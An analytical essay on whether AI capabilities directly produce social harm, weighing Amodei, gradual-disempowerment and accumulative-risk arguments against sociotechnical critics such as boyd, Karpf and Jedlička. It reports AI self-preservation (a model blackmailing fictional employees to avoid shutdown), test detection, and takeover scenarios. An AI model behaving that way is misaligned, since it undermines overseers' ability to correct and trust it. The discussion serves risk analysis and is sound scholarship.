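# Does powerful AI directly produce social harm? The sociotechnical critique of AI threat models

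## Threat models and two accounts of how technology changes society

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often start with what an AI system can do and infer what will happen to society. For example, they may reason that if a model can find security holes in software, criminals will use it to shut down hospitals and power stations. The sociotechnical critique of AI threat models is a group of objections to this kind of inference. Critics argue that it rests on a mistaken theory of technological change, and that institutions, users and existing conflicts decide much of the outcome. Many of them draw on science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another. They do not all make the same claims.

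### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes a route from a hazard, such as an AI capability, to a harm. A capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the route into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm leads to wider damage, called the impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write emails that trick particular employees. The initial harm is the criminal getting into the company's files. If the company makes weapons and the criminal sells its secrets to a foreign state, the resulting deaths are the impact.

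Bernardi and colleagues call the second stage "diffusion", meaning only that people can get access to the system. Most writing about technology uses the word more broadly, for the spread of a technology through a society, including the changes in work, law and habit that its use requires. The broader meaning is the useful one here. A program can be available to everyone on the day of its release and still take years to diffuse in this sense.

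The terminology around threat models is also unsettled. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses "risk modeling" to mean laying out a scenario and then estimating the likelihood and severity of each step, and treats threat modeling as the part that usually involves an adversary. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also wants to keep the terms separate, because "threat" implies someone making the threat, and some AI risks involve no such person. There is no attacker, for example, when a society slowly hands its decisions over to machines because they seem more efficient. Bernardi and colleagues nonetheless count that case as a threat model, and this report follows their broad usage.

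AI companies use threat models to make decisions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the procedure for misuse. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Analysts identify plausible ways a powerful capability could lead to harm and derive capability thresholds from them. A threshold is the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools that person already has. Testers then check whether a new model is approaching a threshold. Meta's safety framework, quoted at length in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), instead starts with catastrophic outcomes to prevent and maps the causal routes that could produce them. It also provides for reassessing whether any barriers to those outcomes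 remain.

To support a conclusion about society rather than just about a machine, a threat model has to cover five steps: capability, access, use, social response and harm. Bernardi and colleagues work through a version of one example, cheap machine-written political text before an election.

The capability is that a language model can write fluent, persuasive political copy at almost no cost. Access means that a campaign, a foreign government or a teenager can get hold of such a model. Use means that one of them produces false stories, about a candidate's record or the date of the vote, and gets them in front of people. In the social response, platforms, newspapers, rival campaigns, election officials and voters ignore the stories, take them down, rebut them or pass them on. Harm is the last step, and Bernardi and colleagues define the initial harm as voters holding false election-relevant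 views *that they otherwise would not hold*. A voter who already believed the candidate was a crook, and then reads a machine-written article saying so, does not count.

The social response is the step most easily left out of a threat model. Bernardi and colleagues include it in their chain as a set of interventions that could interrupt the later stages, rather than as a separate stage. A government might deter the misuse by making it a crime, a platform might label the text, and in an extreme case, officials might rerun the election. A threat model that omits these responses can still be sound, but it describes what would happen if nobody reacted.

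Suppose the capability is certain and each of the other four steps has an even chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones did. The chance of harm from one attempt is then one in sixteen, even though the laboratory test came out positive. But if a hundred people try independently at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99 percent. Leaving out the middle steps can therefore exaggerate a danger a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many people try and whether one success is enough to do the damage. One successful release of a pathogen might be enough, but one successful fake article almost certainly isn't.

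Some threat modellers look beyond the first step from capability to harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces risks from a system's capabilities through a series of intermediate steps, including how the risks grow as they spread through societal systems. But social effects are still the least developed part of these models. Chin, writing as a threat modeller, acknowledges that the literature often neglects second-order effects, such as the political unrest that might follow mass unemployment.

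### The two accounts

The direct-effects account is the view that one can infer a technology's social outcomes mainly from what it can do. The label comes from critics, and the people it describes seldom use it. The sociotechnical account is the view that outcomes arise from a technology together with the institutions, users and interests around it.

On the second account, as Chen and Metcalf describe it in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, an explainer from the research institute Data & Society, analysts should treat technology and society as one system and explain success or failure by how the parts fit together. Chen and Metcalf stress that this means more than the truism that technology and society affect each other. Engineers would still judge whether the code works, and analysts would ask the sociotechnical questions in addition. Chen and Metcalf also complain that policymakers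 and companies now use the word "sociotechnical" so loosely that it has lost much of its value. Later schools, including the social construction of technology and social informatics, have given the idea more exact forms.

In the election example, someone reasoning from direct effects would expect easily produced, persuasive falsehoods to mislead more voters, and still more as the models improve. Someone reasoning sociotechnically would expect the same text to have a large effect in one country and almost none in another, depending on who spreads it, whom voters already trust, and how newspapers and officials respond.

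### Two theses under one name

Critics often call the direct-effects account a case of technological determinism. The term combines two claims, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel separates in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*. The first is that technology develops autonomously, by its own laws, which leave little or no room for human choice. The second is that its effects on society are fixed. Van de Poel attributes both claims to pessimists such as the French thinker Jacques Ellul, and also to optimists who regard progress as inevitable and welcome it.

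Someone can hold that a technology has fixed social effects without believing that technology develops by itself. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the atomic bomb by its very nature requires an authoritarian political structure to keep it under control. But he did not think technology develops by itself; on van de Poel's reading, he attributed its apparent autonomy to our own misconceptions. People chose to build the bomb, but if Winner is right, they could not then choose what kind of authority came with it.

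The opposite combination is just as coherent. Someone may think that competition between companies and states will produce ever more capable AI whatever any one government does, and also that the consequences depend on how well each society prepares. Bernardi and colleagues offer a method that suits this view, since they take as given which capabilities exist and who can get them, and ask how society can still change what follows. They claim that controlling AI at the source gets harder as training gets cheaper, but not that AI is unstoppable. Van de Poel's position is similar. He thinks technologies do become very hard to steer, partly for social reasons such as sunk investment, large organisations and powerful interests, but that their effects remain open and often surprising.

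The distinction matters because evidence against one thesis does not refute the other. A historian who shows that governments and firms steered the development of a machine has refuted autonomy, but not the thesis about effects. Most threat modellers plainly reject autonomy, since a company that sets a threshold for withholding a model assumes that people can decide what to release. Any determinism in their reasoning is therefore about effects.

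Each thesis also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form of technological determinism, often called hard determinism, holds that technology follows its own course and produces a particular kind of society, whatever people want. Soft determinists still regard technology as the leading cause of social change, but they allow that social conditions affect whether people adopt it, how they use it and therefore what effects it has. The American sociologist William Ogburn held a view of this sort in the 1920s, arguing that society has to adjust to major inventions but does so only after a delay, which he called cultural lag. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, argue that technological and social determinism are the ends of a continuum. That seems right, and it makes the accusation of "determinism" less damaging, because a weak version is hard to deny.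 It is harder to say when the strong version comes close to the truth, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe has tried to do by asking what competition forces people to do.

Historians usually trace the term to Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), an American economist and sociologist who argued that working with machines had an independent influence on how people think. The belief spread far beyond scholars. Van de Poel cites the historian Merritt Roe Smith, who found that it had become dogma in the United States by the end of the nineteenth century, and that advertisers then promoted it to the public as a promise of progress. The belief can also help make itself true. Van de Poel points to governments that invest heavily in AI because they fear their rivals will, and so bring about the race they thought was already under way. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change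 Driving History?* (2026), an article in Technology and Society, opens with a similar remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people think it does, and that has consequences.

### The coal mines

The word "socio-technical" came out of British coal mining. Eric Trist gives a first-hand account in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). In 1949 he was at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which was studying ways to raise industrial output without much new capital. Productivity in the recently nationalised coal industry was not rising in step with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent.

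Before mechanisation, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole job of getting coal and managed themselves. The new "longwall" method put many more men on a much longer coal face. Managers gave each man a single task and left supervisors to coordinate the tasks. The machinery disappointed because this arrangement broke up the teams the work depended on.

Trist learned that this was not inevitable from Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute. Bamforth had gone back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men in a new seam working in self-governing groups again, with modern equipment. They swapped jobs and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. Output was high and accidents were infrequent. The coal board's divisional managers did not want the news to spread, so they stopped the research. They also objected to any mention of the seam in *Some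 social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951), which described ordinary longwall working.

A later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, *Alternative Work Organizations*, compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. One had 38 men in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. The other had a single team of 41 men who rotated jobs and shared their pay equally. After allowing for differences in the seam and haulage, the researchers found that the first face produced 78 percent of its potential and the second 95 percent. Absence was 20 percent on the first and 8.2 percent on the second.

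They could also see what had reduced output. Men on the divided face spent 32 percent of their time on work outside the main cycle, and most of that was work one group had made for another. The men who shovelled coal, for instance, left an average of 11 percent of it behind, and the next shift had to clear it before starting its own job. Nobody objected much, because the extra work was paid.

This is good evidence that the machinery did not determine the result, but it comes from a single pair of coal faces. Trist and colleagues claim to have established only the direction of the difference, not its size. The men on the better-performing face had also picked their own team-mates, so some of the gap may reflect who they were rather than how they organised themselves.

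It is weaker evidence against soft determinism, because mechanisation had pushed pit after pit into the same fragmented pattern and the exceptions had trouble lasting. In the East Midlands, another set of self-governing teams did unusually well with a new method of continuous mining. Then a new divisional chairman ended the research, and the union negotiated special rates for the men who ran the new equipment, which split the teams. The old system was back within a year or two. Trist himself wrote that changes in technology could profoundly alter a society, including its chances of survival.

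## The case for reasoning from capability to harm

Many AI threat modellers start from a position close to Trist's remark about a society's chances of survival. The more careful ones take institutions and habits into account. They identify a feature of society that has kept a danger small so far, such as a dictator's need for soldiers who will obey him, and argue that capable AI would remove that feature.

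Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the fullest versions of this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people appear around 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. They stand for copies of an AI model running in a data centre. A national security adviser would have to ask whether the newcomers might seize control, whether terrorists or a dictator might use them, and whether they would upend the economy even if they were peaceful. The whole essay depends on AI reaching that level, which Amodei thought could happen within a year or two, though he allowed that it could take considerably longer.

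### What one person can do

The simplest argument from capability to harm is that as technology improves, one person can harm more people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, starts from the idea that technology amplifies people's intentions. Someone with a rock might have hurt five people, someone with a bomb a few hundred years ago a hundred, and someone with a nuclear weapon in 1945 a quarter of a million. A nuclear winter today could harm almost five billion. The chapter concludes that if AI is far more powerful than every earlier tool, one person misusing it could harm everybody.

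The numbers are illustrative, and Grey and Segerie's only source for them is a public debate. The starting idea is that a tool that makes all its users more powerful also makes the worst of them more powerful. This is not controversial, and the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, one of the best-known sociotechnical writers, holds a version of it.

The series is flawed because it compares one man's rock with the output of a state. No single person could have used a nuclear weapon in 1945. It took a government at war, an industrial programme employing more than a hundred thousand people, and a bomber crew. The series shows that the reach of large organisations has grown enormously, but organisations are restrained by budgets, superiors and rivals, and a lone killer is not. The series would extend to individuals only if AI could do the work of an organisation.

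Amodei argues that powerful AI could directly produce social harm. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and he thinks the two seldom go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a good career to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who mailed bombs, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, but none of them managed to use a contagious agent. Amodei fears that a model could coach an ordinary person through the process over weeks or months, much as a technical support line helps someone fix a computer, so that people with the motive to kill would no longer usually lack the ability.

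A rough calculation shows why this worries him. The expected number of attempts per year is the number of people able to make one multiplied by each person's chance of trying. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide had the skills to follow basic virus assembly protocols in 2022. If we assume, for illustration, that each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year, we would expect one attempt about every 330 years. If AI gave the same skills to 30 million people with the same chance of trying, we would expect three attempts a year. If Amodei is right that experts are unusually unlikely to want to make an attempt, the number would be higher.

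The argument also needs the defences to be weak, because an attempt to cause harm can fail. Amodei gives reasons to think they are. Companies that make DNA to order could screen out dangerous requests, but he cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. (Grey and Segerie explain that the researchers disguised their orders, for instance by splitting them between companies.) A pathogen also spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. Grey and Segerie put the cost of developing a new virus at around $100,000 and of a vaccine at possibly more than $1 billion. Amodei is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defenders might keep up if they invest enough.

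Amodei mostly assumes that somebody will try. He says the best objection to his view is that most violent loners may lack the patience for a project lasting months, or may dislike a weapon that could infect them and can't be aimed. AI Impacts, a research group that has catalogued arguments for existential risk and replies to them, lists the general form of this objection, which is that developing a catastrophic technology may not make its use highly likely. Amodei replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists do show patience, and that even a very rare motive only has to appear once. This is a good reason to take precautions, but it is little evidence of how many such people there are, and he says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible.

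### Rulers who need fewer people

Amodei worries more about established powers than about lone killers. Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what those people will do. A force of autonomous drones would have no such limits, and a handful of people might be able to command it. Grey and Segerie make a related point about war. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false and ignored it. If the system had been fully automated, there might have been no one to question the warning.

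Besides the drones, Amodei describes surveillance that could make sense of a whole population's conversations, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice good enough to plan the use of the other tools. He gives reasons to doubt each check that might stop a government from using them. Nuclear deterrence might fail if AI could find submarines or disable warning satellites, or if a takeover by surveillance and propaganda never produced a clear moment at which to threaten retaliation. Rival states could build countermeasures, but only with AI of similar power, and the leader might keep pulling ahead because each generation of models helps to build the next. American law might not help much either. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record everything people say in public places. Until now, such recordings would have been useless because nobody could sort through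 them.

Amodei gives arguments for these claims about institutions, though he admits that his arguments about weapons are mostly about what might be feasible. He argues much more briefly about propaganda, and infers directly from what a system might do to what would happen to a society. He expects that an AI companion that had known someone for years could probably instil almost any ideology in many people, perhaps most. His evidence is that some users have already fallen in love with chatbots or developed delusions while using them. That some people are susceptible does not tell us how a whole population would respond, especially one that knew who controlled the chatbot.

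Another gap in the argument is the period before the drones exist. A ruler who has them can do without obedient soldiers, but first engineers have to build them, officials have to pay for them, and officers have to hand over command. All of those people can refuse, leak or stall, and anyone defending this kind of threat model has to explain why too few of them would.

### Systems that no longer obey

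Most of Amodei's argument about loss of control concerns the AI systems themselves. He argues that training is unpredictable and sometimes produces strange behaviour. Some of that behaviour will be persistent and coherent, and some will be destructive. In one laboratory experiment, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. Amodei rejects the view that AI systems will inevitably seek power, because he thinks its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He also rejects the view that training models to follow instructions ensures that nothing can go wrong.

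Critics have called such experiments artificial because the researchers set up situations that invite bad behaviour. Amodei answers that real training may contain similar traps that developers recognise only afterwards. He also doubts that testing before release will catch every problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested during some of its tests.

He says less about what society would do next. He doubts that other AI systems could keep a rogue one in check, because companies use similar training methods and their models might all fail in the same way. He argues only briefly that his 50 million geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. Although they lack bodies, he says, they could control robots, or manipulate or pay people to act for them.

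This is the least developed social step in any of his scenarios. AI Impacts points out that power takes many forms, and an advantage in competence may not beat all the others. Its catalogue also includes the awkward case of companies, which are more competent than any individual and have not taken over the world. Someone defending Amodei could reply that companies are made of people, who can quit, sue or talk to the police. That is a reasonable reply, but it again depends on AI lacking a social check, and the scenario needs to develop that argument further.

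### Influence lost by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI improves step by step and people become unable to influence the economy, culture or the state. This requires no takeover, and no AI system has to plot against anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep these institutions serving them partly through explicit control, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly through a less visible kind that comes from being needed. Businesses supply what people want because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of control matters more, and that it is easy to overlook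 because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

If AI replaced most workers, this arrangement would weaken. People might still live well on investments or government payments while making fewer and fewer of the decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until ordinary people struggled to afford necessities, even though the economy was very rich.

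Culture and government would change in parallel. Belief systems that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but those that AI systems spread among themselves would not face that limit. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies enriched by AI can also spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, and so affect the institutions that might repair the damage.

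Amodei has a similar worry. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. In response to the objection that businesses adopt new technology slowly, he agrees that many do, and says this is why he gave a range of one to five years for his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. But he thinks slow adoption will only delay the displacement, because new firms built around AI can help the old ones adopt it or put them out of business.

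Kulveit and colleagues give a reason for nearly every social step. Firms delegate to AI because it decides faster and is cheap to copy. Regulations and taxes fall more heavily on human labour. Workers stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes them even easier to replace. Chin turns the scenario into a risk pathway and places much of the remedy in its social steps, through managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

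The argument depends on a large technical premise, that AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost all cognitive work. Earlier machines replaced people only in particular tasks, so people could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues present this premise as a possibility, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios in general assume uninterrupted progress. The other doubtful step is Kulveit and colleagues' claim that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't. This is plausible for stock trading but less so for surgery, where patients, insurers and courts may all insist on a responsible human.

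A gradual process can also end abruptly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller AI-related disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions are familiar subjects of AI ethics, including disinformation, surveillance and job loss. Kasirzadeh argues that the people who study these problems and the people who study extinction may be looking at different stages of the same process.

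She borrows her method from systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance spreads through connected parts that amplify it until it crosses a threshold and the whole system changes state. A small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets, for example, and the failure of one power station can bring down a grid. To show how this might happen to a civilisation, she imagines the year 2040. Fabricated evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals attack power grids through networks of household devices, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

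Kasirzadeh argues that the economy, politics and the military are connected closely enough for trouble in one to spread to the others. But she assumes in her thought experiment that social responses fail, for instance that workers have too little time to retrain and that new jobs never appear in large numbers. She also doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can tell whether a real society is approaching one or going through temporary difficulties.

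Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which greenhouse gases accumulate because they stay in the air. A disinformation scandal or a data breach may leave lasting damage, but it may also lead to a new law or a more sceptical public. Her diagram allows for partial recoveries by showing a line that zigzags upwards. The hypothesis depends on damage outpacing repair over many years, which the 2040 story illustrates but does not establish.

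### Why refusing may not help

Several of these scenarios rely on competition to explain why people don't stop even if they can see where things are going. Allan Dafoe worked out the logic of this in 2015, without any particular AI scenario in mind. His paper *On Technological Determinism* reviewed 60 references from three leading STS journals and found that scholars mostly use the phrase "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims. He proposed using it for claims that put more weight than usual on technology's tendency to develop autonomously or to shape society.

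Dafoe then asked under what conditions such claims hold. He thinks determinists and their constructivist opponents, who stress how social groups shape technology, can both be right, and that the most important condition is the scale of analysis. In Trist's coal mines, for example, a study of two neighbouring coal faces would show that people organised the same machinery in very different ways, while a study of British mining over half a century would show that machines replaced hand-working almost everywhere.

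Dafoe proposed a mechanism called military–economic adaptationism to explain how choice at the small scale can coexist with a fairly fixed path at the large one. States and firms try out different technologies and ways of organising themselves. The states and firms that adopt those bringing wealth or military strength grow, and they conquer their rivals or take their customers. The rivals either copy them or decline. After enough rounds, the survivors resemble one another in whatever gave the advantage, even if nobody wanted that result. Dafoe treats this as one case of a more general theory of selection among "sociotechnical" arrangements, which can also include constructivist theories as cases.

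Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, so leaders push harder for it when the international system is more competitive.

Japan shows both sides of the mechanism. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, during a long civil war, and rival warlords quickly adopted them. After 1600 the Tokugawa shoguns pacified the country, restricted foreign contact and tightly controlled gunmaking. For more than two centuries they had no serious rival and could leave military technology largely unchanged. In 1853 an American squadron that included steam warships arrived and demanded access to Japanese ports. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen. The new government introduced compulsory elementary schooling in 1872 and conscription in 1873, ended the privileges of the samurai,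 built a modern navy, and defeated Russia in 1905.

Japan stood still while no competitor could punish it for doing so. When competitors appeared, it changed within a generation, and the change went far beyond weapons. But Japan's rulers still had choices. They kept the emperor, modelled their navy on Britain's and drew heavily on Germany for their army. Britain, Germany, Russia and the United States all fielded industrial armed forces under very different kinds of government, so competition had narrowed the range of viable armies much more than the range of viable governments.

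In their argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. A state that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. On this account, competition favoured ordinary people because the technology of the time required so many workers and soldiers. If AI labour and AI weapons required very few, the same competition would stop favouring ordinary people. This seems to me the strongest form of the gradual argument, because it relies on a known historical pressure and changes only the technology.

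The argument is still easy to overstate. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing, because the winner's weapons can make a victory look inevitable in hindsight. *No True Scotland*, an essay on surprising technological differences between premodern societies, suggests that more paths were workable than people tend to think. Dafoe's mechanism could accommodate many of those cases, since isolated societies faced little competition. But the same reasoning implies that societies still have a choice of paths wherever competitors can shelter from one another or agree on limits.

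Amodei argues that competition makes it impossible to stop AI or even slow it substantially. If one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would carry on. He writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable once the transistor was invented, which brings him closer to the autonomy thesis than most threat modellers. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, a UIC Law Library commentary on the essay, objects that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature, when leaders like him choose to run it.

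Dafoe's mechanism supports Amodei's view that a single company that refuses probably changes little. But it does not show that competitors can never agree to refuse together, or that governments can't change the terms on which they compete. Amodei assumes that they can in his own proposals, which would deny advanced chips to authoritarian states and put companies in democracies under common rules, giving everyone more time. The pressure to race is strong, but it depends on decisions such as whether to grant export licences.

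### Planning for the worst load

A threat modeller can also defend planning for these scenarios without claiming that they are likely. An engineer who designs the spillway of a dam may plan for a flood larger than any on record. She wants the dam to survive such a flood, even though she isn't predicting one. Similarly, a company deciding whether to release a model may assume that DNA suppliers will fail to screen orders and that the police will notice nothing, because it controls its own safeguards and cannot count on anyone else's. Amodei takes this attitude when he writes of the risks he describes that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood."

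The defence works well for cheap precautions. On a simple calculation, a precaution is worth taking if it lowers the probability of the harm by more than its cost divided by the size of the loss. A $1 billion safeguard against a $10 trillion disaster has to lower the probability by more than one in ten thousand, and deciding whether it does so doesn't require an accurate forecast. Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests, which Amodei says account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models, are plausibly such a precaution.

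The same calculation shows the limits of this defence. If the precaution costs $1 trillion, perhaps because it means holding back a useful technology for years, it has to lower the probability of disaster by ten percentage points, so the case for it depends on whether the disaster was ever that likely. Worst-case analysis can show that a route to disaster exists and how bad the disaster would be, but not how likely that route is or whether a government should prioritise it over other problems. Amodei accepts part of this. He wants regulation to begin with transparency requirements, and says that more drastic action would need stronger evidence than existed when he wrote.

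He sometimes goes beyond those limits. He writes that he would bet "pretty strongly" against the labour market adjusting to AI roughly as it did to earlier machines, and that there is a serious risk of a major biological attack within a few years of such attacks becoming widely possible. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of eventual disempowerment substantial. These are judgements of likelihood, so they can't be defended as the worst-case assumptions a safety analyst is entitled to make. They need evidence about what employers, suppliers, officials and voters would do.

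The comparison with engineering also supports this reasoning less than it seems to. The dam's designer has rainfall records and knows the strength of concrete, so she can decide how bad a flood to plan for. Nobody has comparable records for the strength of a society's defences against powerful AI, and if an analyst assumes there are no defences, almost any capability leads to catastrophe. People can also respond to warnings, unlike rivers. For example, a gene-synthesis company that reads about its failures can start checking its orders.

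## The argument that AI threat models leave society out

A company that responds to a warning is a small example of what critics say AI threat models leave out. People notice a danger, argue about it and change what they do, so a new capability may arrive in a society quite different from the one the modeller had in mind. No critic sets this objection out formally. Pieced together from several of them, it runs as follows:

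1. The scenario infers social effects mainly from what AI systems will be able to do.
2. It holds institutions and public reaction still while the technology advances.
3. Earlier technologies did not have their effects in that way.
4. So the scenario's conclusion about society is unsupported.

The fourth line is a modest claim, because a conclusion can lack support and still be true. Some critics go further and call the scenarios unlikely, which would require another premise about how often societies prevent such dangers.

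### Who holds which premise

The first premise is the main complaint of danah boyd, who founded the research institute Data & Society. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, boyd (2024) writes that determinism has the form "if x, then y", where a given step makes a given outcome inevitable. Both salesmen and critics make such claims, for example that "social media will connect the world" or that "social media will destroy democracy". Investors reward the optimistic claims, while newspapers and funders reward the gloomy ones. In the interview *A Sociology of Dragons* (boyd and Doyuran, 2025), boyd worries that academic colleagues and even friends have adopted the technology industry's belief in inevitability.

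Instead, boyd proposes thinking in probabilities. A bridge that joins two cities for the first time makes some futures more likely and others less likely, while a bridge to nowhere changes very little. Chemotherapy improves a patient's chances by an amount that depends on the cancer and the patient. But boyd is just as impatient with the idea that anything might happen, since some futures are more likely than others.

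In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Dave Karpf responds to two warnings from the spring of 2023. One was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The other was a newspaper article by Yuval Harari and two co-authors, who thought that people might no longer be running the American presidential race by 2028. Karpf objects that such warnings treat AI as a natural force, like a hurricane, and cover only the kind of failure in which a technology works as advertised and has bad results at scale. For example, Apple sold AirTags for finding lost keys, and they worked so well that stalkers began slipping them into women's bags.

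A technology can also work badly and still spread. Karpf cites the automated welfare systems in Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. These systems made poor decisions from poor data and hid the reasons from the public. A threat modeller who starts from capability could miss such a case, because the system would do badly in a test and so look harmless. Reasoning from capability can therefore understate harm as well as exaggerate it.

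Karpf's own forecast has held up less well. He said flatly that artificial general intelligence was not near, and his evidence included a Google chatbot that had invented a book. A 2023 chatbot's mistakes are weak evidence about today's systems. In January 2026 Karpf asked what would follow if Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was as good as people said.

He also offers a version of the third premise. In an interview with the podcast publisher Flux, he recalled the enthusiasm for "big data" some fifteen years ago, when data scientists promised to find the patterns behind everything from the economy to romance. Little of this came true, he says, because people turned out to be more complicated than the forecasters had assumed. This is a good reason to distrust sales claims, but it's weaker evidence about danger. The promises failed partly because the technology did less than its sellers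 claimed, so the case doesn't show what happens when a technology works as promised.

His remarks about journalism fit the critique better. Many publications have owners who will accept mediocre writing if it costs less. A reporter working for one of them can lose her job to a model that writes worse than she does, while a more demanding owner would keep her. We could not tell which will happen by testing how well the model writes.

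The historian G. Pascal Zachary, writing in Technology and Society, finds reasoning like the first premise throughout American public life. His main example is a video that Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025, which warned that automation might destroy nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. Zachary says Sanders describes AI as a force from outside society, to which people can only adapt. But Sanders also proposes a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job. He isn't treating society as fixed, because he thinks laws could prevent much of the misery. Zachary is more convincing when he complains that public figures discuss only "guardrails" for AI and hardly ever what people should design it to do.

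AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, makes a different criticism under the same name. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object that AI leaders treat the *arrival* of artificial general intelligence as settled. Once people assume it is coming, they ask how to give it human values and stop asking whether they want it. The assumption then constrains every other policy, when governments ought to treat artificial general intelligence as one outcome they could promote or avoid.

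This objection applies to the autonomy thesis but not to the thesis about effects. If Loi and colleagues are right, a society can decline to build such a system, but that leaves open what the system would do to a society that built it. One of their examples is also less deterministic than they suggest. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote that life could go on as usual only if current trends in AI effectively stopped. They may be wrong about the trends, but they were extrapolating from them rather than claiming that the outcome was inevitable.

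*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) has the same problem. It compares three manifestos and concludes that each presents AI's course as predetermined. Yet by the paper's own account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe people out, wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The Distributed AI Research Institute thinks communities can refuse harmful systems. Even the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, regards regulation as an enemy that could prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute does reason in the way boyd describes, but it thinks people can still determine the "x".

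### What Jedlička says the gradual scenarios omit

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, comes closest to asserting the whole argument. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating damage. These are harder to fault for leaving society out, because both make a serious attempt to include the economy, culture and politics. He credits them for that, but thinks their method is still deterministic, because technology drives most of the change and society mostly yields to it.

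Jedlička's central complaint is that both scenarios contain only positive feedback, so that every disturbance makes the next one worse. Positive feedback reinforces a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. A fuller model would also include negative feedback, which dampens change, as a thermostat does. Layoffs, for instance, might lead to strikes, and strikes to a law that makes layoffs expensive.

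Some models clearly deserve this criticism. Jedlička mentions one by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a singularity. They say they assume no outside disruption apart from limited resources. But "exclusively" is too strong for his main targets. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes partial recoveries. By Jedlička's own account, Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt, a form of negative feedback, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would suppress it.

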